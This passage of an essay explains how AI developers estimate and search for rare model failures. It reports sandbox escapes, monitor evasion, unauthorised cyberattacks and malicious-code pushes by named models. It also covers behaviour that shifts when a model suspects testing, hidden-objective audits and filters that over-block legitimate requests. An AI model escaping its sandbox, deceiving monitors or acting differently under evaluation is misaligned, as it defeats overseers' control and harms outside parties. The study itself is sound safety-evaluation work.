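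Their forecasts of the highest p were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for the log-normal fit. An unbiased forecast would be too low about half the time, so theirs tended to overestimate the risk. Overestimating is usually the better error for a safety test, though a company that gets too many false warnings may start to ignore them.

The forecasts were more accurate in a smaller but more realistic experiment. Jones and colleagues collected 100 to 500 answers to each request from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked whether they contained a key piece of harmful information. Their forecasts of the highest p in the larger set were typically wrong by a factor of about 1.5, compared with a factor of 3 for simply assuming that it would equal the highest p in the test. When p rose above one half only in the larger set, Jones and colleagues predicted this 75% of the time. The task was easier than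 in the main experiment, because the larger set had at most 10,000 requests and the probabilities were high enough to measure by sampling.

They also forecast how often Claude 3.5 Sonnet would choose a misaligned action, such as seeking power, in multiple-choice questions under 100,000 different system prompts. On individual questions, their forecasts had about half the error of the log-normal fit. When they combined results from several questions, the two methods did about equally well.

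### Too few extreme points

Even if the scores do have an exponential tail, estimating its scale from only ten scores leaves an uncertainty of about 1/√10, or 32%. In the example with a forecast of 1.7%, an error that large in either direction would change the forecast to about 0.5% or 4%, even if the starting point at 1,000 prompts were exact.

Using more scores would reduce this uncertainty, but the additional scores might not follow the same line. A test of 100 prompts already has this problem, because its ten highest scores come from the top 10% of prompts, which may behave differently from the top 0.001%. This may be one reason larger tests gave better forecasts.

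A straight-line forecast also can't predict a new kind of failure. If one prompt in 50,000 contains a phrase that makes the model fail every time, a test of 1,000 prompts will probably include no such prompt, and the other scores wouldn't reveal the failure. Jones and colleagues tested forecasts for sets of prompts up to about a thousand times larger than the test set. They expect the method to extend to billions of requests but haven't checked this.

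The methods for estimating a single prompt's risk could improve these forecasts. With 100 answers per prompt, a tester can't measure a p much below 1%, and using the probability of one fixed sentence leaves out other harmful answers. Angell and colleagues suggest using their own single-prompt estimates instead. Jones and colleagues had already proposed importance sampling for this. They also suggest that testers stop sampling early from prompts unlikely to be among the worst ten.

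### Checking an estimate

All four groups checked their estimates in a range where they could also measure the answer directly, but the estimates matter most at much lower probabilities, where no such check is possible. A tester can still repeat the whole procedure with a different starting sample or sampling distribution. Large differences between runs show that the estimate is unreliable, but agreement doesn't prove it is right, since every run could miss the same region.

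Researchers also disagree about how to score these methods. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) point out that underestimates can miss real failures, while overestimates create false alarms and waste testing effort. The scores Wu and Hilton used are undefined when a method estimates zero. They avoided this problem by adjusting the estimates, but the adjustment requires knowing the true probabilities. Parulekar and Liu propose other scores and an estimator that uses successive thresholds.

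A grader's false alarms are easier to check for than the failures it misses. Suppose a model fails once in 100,000 answers, and a grader wrongly flags 1 in 10,000 good ones. The grader will raise about ten false alarms for every real failure, making the estimated failure rate about 11 times the true rate. A person can correct this by reviewing the flagged answers, since there are few of them. Finding the missed failures would mean reading the many more answers that the grader passed.

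With importance sampling, a tester who recorded Q(x) for every prompt can reweight the same results for a new prompt distribution P(x) instead of running a new test. In the earlier example, if dose questions grew from 0.1% to 1% of requests, each failure's weight would rise from 0.002 to 0.02, and the estimated error rate would rise to 1 in 10,000. Reweighting works only for kinds of prompts that the tester sampled well, so it can't account for people who study the model's refusals and invent requests that nobody had sent before.

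## What does searching for the worst case add?

A worst-case search looks for inputs that make a model fail, however rare they are. It can find failures that a random sample of any practical size would miss, but it doesn't show how often those failures happen.

### What a found failure proves

In the fruit harvest problem, a tester searching for the worst case could find the multiplication 35 × 43 and report that Gemini fails about half the time on variants that contain it. Gemini's failure rate across all variants was 0.095%. To convert one rate to the other, the tester has to know that only one variant in 540 contains that multiplication.

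Searching for the worst case is usually called red-teaming. The share of attempts that succeed depends largely on the searcher's skill, which is one reason OpenAI's hard prompts did not predict failures in real traffic well.

One confirmed failure still disproves a claim that a model never does something, and it gives developers a case to study. Once a person has ruled out a grading mistake, the tester should run the prompt many more times to learn whether it fails half the time or once in 10,000 runs.

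After studying Mythos 5, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that developers treat bad behavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even when the model's reasoning mentions that the situation is simulated.

### How people and programs search

In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) searched for failures in AI agents that drove a simulated car or controlled a simulated human body. A well-trained agent rarely fails, so its own record contains few failures to learn from. They therefore trained a failure predictor on related agents that failed more often, then used it to choose starting situations for the agent under test. This method found failures orders of magnitude faster than random testing, in minutes to hours instead of days. They also reweighted the results to estimate the failure rate.

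Suppose an agent fails in one situation in 100,000, and half of those failures fall in the 1% of situations the predictor rates most likely to cause failure. Finding a failure takes 100,000 random tests on average, but only 2,000 if testing is limited to that 1%. Limiting the search this way misses the other half of the failures. The method also depends on the stronger agent failing in the same situations as the weaker ones.

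Later researchers applied similar ideas to language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models with Language Models*, Perez, Huang and colleagues (2022) had one model write questions for another and found tens of thousands of offensive replies. Angell and colleagues used a less safe variant of a model to estimate how often the model gives rare harmful answers, much as Uesato and colleagues used weaker agents.

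Developers now search for worst cases in several ways. Human red-teamers can notice odd behavior that nobody told them to look for, but they are slow and their effort is hard to standardize. A developer can instead train a model to draw out a described behavior by rewarding it whenever the target model's answer matches the description. The trained model can end up repeating one trick that works, so developers often reward variety as well.

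Anthropic's Petri and Bloom, both released in 2025, test models in whole scenarios. In Petri, one model plays the users and simulates the tools the target model works with, and another scores the transcripts. Bloom starts from a description of a single behavior, generates scenarios that might bring it out, and measures how often the behavior appears and how severe it is.

UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reports tests with Petri in which GPT-6 Astra made unauthorized attacks more often than earlier OpenAI models. AISI turned off the classifiers that normally block such activity to measure what Astra would attempt without them. Comparing the models is useful because they faced the same kind of test, but Bloom's and Petri's rates are averages over scenarios that a model wrote or a tester selected.

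### When a search finds nothing

In June 2026, Anthropic reported that an automated assessment had found a low level of misaligned behavior in Mythos 5, similar to Opus 4.8's. The next month, Mythos 5 attacked outsiders in AISI's cybersecurity test. In AISI's later hacking scenarios, it tried to deliver malicious code far more often than Opus 4.8 did. The June assessment covered many other kinds of behavior but gave little indication that Mythos 5 would act this way.

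A search that finds no flaw is informative only if it would probably have found one that was there. Developers can measure this probability, called the search's power, by planting flaws. They train or instruct a model to misbehave in a known way, give it to testers who don't know what the flaw is, and count how often the testers find it.

In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a hidden goal and asked four teams to investigate it. Three teams discovered the goal. The fourth, which could only send the model prompts and read its answers, did not. Four teams are too few to measure precisely how often an audit would find a hidden goal, but the result suggests that success depends on access to the model's internals and training data, which outside testers often lack.

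Anthropic checked Bloom in a similar way in 2025, using versions of Claude with instructions to behave oddly. Bloom distinguished the altered model from the normal one for nine out of ten planted behaviors. Bloom had a description of each behavior it was looking for, so the result gives little evidence of how well it finds flaws that nobody has thought of.

Suppose a developer plants 20 flaws and a search finds 18. The search's estimated power is 90%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 68% to 99%. If the same search also finds nine flaws that nobody planted, the developer can estimate that there are ten such flaws in total (9/0.9), so one remains. Software engineers call this error seeding. It underestimates the number of remaining flaws if the real ones are harder to find than the planted ones, which is likely when people plant the kinds of flaws they know how to look for.

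Known incidents can also be used to test a search. When Anthropic searched 481 million transcripts for unauthorized access to outside systems, it found the four incidents it already knew about. That is reassuring, but a search with only a 47% chance of catching each incident would still find all four about 5% of the time. The incidents weren't a fair sample either, since Anthropic had found them with earlier searches and may have designed the new one with them in mind.

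In its August risk report, Anthropic says its experience with training processes designed to be adversarial makes it "somewhat unlikely" that its models have severe, pervasive misalignment it hasn't noticed. It relies on other arguments to reach its stronger conclusion of "very unlikely".

### Bounds over a family of prompts

A tester can make a stronger claim about a limited set of prompts, such as every question that a template can produce. Eshra and colleagues cite work by Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) that gives probabilistic guarantees over specified distributions of prompts. A simple guarantee of this kind takes three steps:

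1. Define the family and how likely each prompt in it is.
2. Draw n prompts independently and grade one answer to each.
3. Calculate an exact confidence interval for the failure rate, known as a Clopper–Pearson interval.

With two failures in 250 prompts, the 95% interval for the failure rate is about 0.1% to 2.9%. This holds however failures are spread across the family, as long as the grading is correct and the model's settings stay the same.

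The interval limits the average failure rate over the family, not the failure probability of its worst prompt. If the tester can measure the failure probability p(x) for each of 1,000 sampled prompts, then by the 3/n rule they can be 95% confident that no more than about 0.3% of the family is more likely to fail than the worst prompt in the sample.

The remaining 0.3% can contain all of the failures. Variants with 35 × 43 make up 0.19% of the harvest family, so a random sample of 1,000 variants has a 16% chance of including none of them.

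Testing every prompt in the family closes this gap. Kim and colleagues did this with templates that had about 100,000 variants each. If the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, a complete test can prove that no prompt in the family fails. If its answers are partly random, running each prompt once can't prove this. The result also doesn't extend to prompts outside the family, and there are too many of those to test. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10^400 different 100-word prompts.

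### Mythos 5.2 in a weakened sandbox

Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos 5.2 show that a rate over chosen scenarios can support comparisons between models. Anthropic deliberately weakened a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach, and measured how often models used credentials or files from outside it. Pogorelec (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*, reports that Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5.

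The drop from 39% is too large to be chance in a test of any reasonable size, since about 20 scenarios per model would usually be enough to detect it. Detecting a true difference between 3.1% and 3.3% would take about 120,000 scenarios per model, so the figures don't show that Mythos 5.2 is better than Opus 5.5.

They also don't show how often Mythos 5.2 breaks rules in ordinary work, because most sandboxes don't have a deliberate flaw. Suppose one working session in 1,000 offered a similar opportunity and the models behaved as they did in the test. Mythos 5.2 would then go outside its sandbox in 31 sessions per million and Mythos 5 in 390. Nobody has published how often such opportunities arise, but they do arise. Anthropic reports that an outside partner saw an earlier model, Mythos 5.1, exploit a sandbox flaw to read files beyond its environment, an incident it rated as low severity.

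Mythos 5.2 may also have behaved better because it suspected it was being tested. AISI researchers tracked this suspicion in pre-release models. In 96% of runs of one test, Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be under evaluation, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on work by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues. Their *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026) concludes that many of the properties that make AI agents possible to monitor are weakening.

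Anthropic's own figure is lower because it measures something narrower. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) explains that an investigator with tools for reading the model's internal activity reviewed each transcript from an automated audit. A judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice in 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

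If a is the share of scenarios in which a model recognizes a test, then

observed rate = a × (rate when it recognizes a test) + (1 − a) × (rate when it doesn't).

The table shows the extreme case in which Mythos 5.2 never breaks out when it recognizes a test. The 43% and 96% figures come from other tests, so the table shows only how much the answer depends on *a*.

| Assumed share of scenarios recognized as tests | Rate in the other scenarios |
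|---|---|
| 0% | 3.1% |
| 43% | 5.4% |
| 96% | 78% |

Awareness alone could explain the drop from 39% only if it prevented about 92% of the failures. That is impossible if awareness affects only 43% of scenarios and failures would otherwise be equally common in all of them. It is possible if awareness affects 96% of scenarios, but a model can consider that a situation might be a test without acting differently because of it. Better training therefore probably explains at least part of the improvement, though we can't tell how much from these figures.

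cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how awareness changes the model's behavior. A developer could estimate this by running the same scenarios with and without the features that give a test away. Anthropic and AISI also disagree about whether training or awareness explains why models newer than Mythos 5 behaved better in their studies of the July incident, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

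A different AISI experiment gave a much higher figure for Mythos 5.2. The researchers had models try to escape simulated sandboxes while a monitor checked their actions but not their reasoning. In the most weakly protected sandbox, 凤凰网 reports, Mythos 5.2 escaped without setting off an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of all its runs. If it refused equally often in this sandbox, about 16% of runs there ended in an undetected escape. This experiment mainly measured what the model could do when asked, while Anthropic's measured what *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes* (Kovacs, 2026) calls a tendency to escape, which can fall even as a model gets better at escaping.

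### Should the worst case be the standard?

The argument for judging a system by its worst case is strongest when someone is searching for that case. Suppose a user who sends a request once has a 0.01% chance of getting a harmful answer. An attacker who automates 20,000 attempts at the same request has an 86% chance of getting at least one. The attacker may also find a wording that works far more often, as Angell and colleagues did when they had a model rewrite harmful requests. They can then share it, so a failure that was almost absent from past traffic can become common within days.

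The other main reason to search for the worst case is that some harm is irreversible. A company can refund a wrong charge, and a million good answers may outweigh the harm from a few bad ones. But good answers can't undo the release of a dangerous pathogen, and there may be no second chance to fix the model.

One objection is that every system has a worst case. In UK government tests, experts found some way around the safeguards of every system, so a rule that no input may cause a failure would ban them all without ranking them. Testers can instead measure how much effort it takes to find a failure. By that measure, safeguards have improved, even though the worst case is as bad as before. The time those experts needed to find a general way around a model's safety rules rose from minutes to several hours between generations of models.

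Guarding against rare misuse also blocks legitimate requests. Suppose one request in 100,000 is seriously harmful, and a filter wrongly blocks 1% of the rest. It then blocks about 1,000 harmless requests for each harmful one it could stop. If each wrongly blocked request costs a user $1, the filter is worthwhile only if a harmful request would do more than $1,000 in damage.

Recent Claude models show that guarding against the worst case can cause false alarms, and that there is some room to reduce them. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) describes a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to bypass Opus 5.5's cybersecurity safeguards, while the company works on reducing false alarms. In early tests of Fable 5.2, the same underlying model as Mythos 5.2 but with stricter safeguards, Anthropic recorded about 55% fewer blocks than with Fable 5.1. Pogorelec reports that the company considers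 the new safeguards just as robust. If the company is right, more than half of the earlier blocks added no protection.

Critics can also object that worst-case standards direct effort toward inputs nobody will send. RareTrap found that random strings of characters can make models write extremely long answers, but repairing this may help users less than fixing a mistake that affects one in a thousand common requests. Eshra and colleagues argue instead that a well-aligned model should keep severe behavior rare under every prompt distribution of this kind. Their view is more persuasive for a public service, where an attacker could send such strings to run up costs, than for a tool that only a company's staff use.

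A developer can apply different standards to different subjects and users. Fable's strictest safeguards cover cybersecurity and biology, where misuse could do the most damage. An older model, Opus 4.8 or Opus 5, answers blocked requests. Organizations that need the blocked abilities can apply for access to Mythos.
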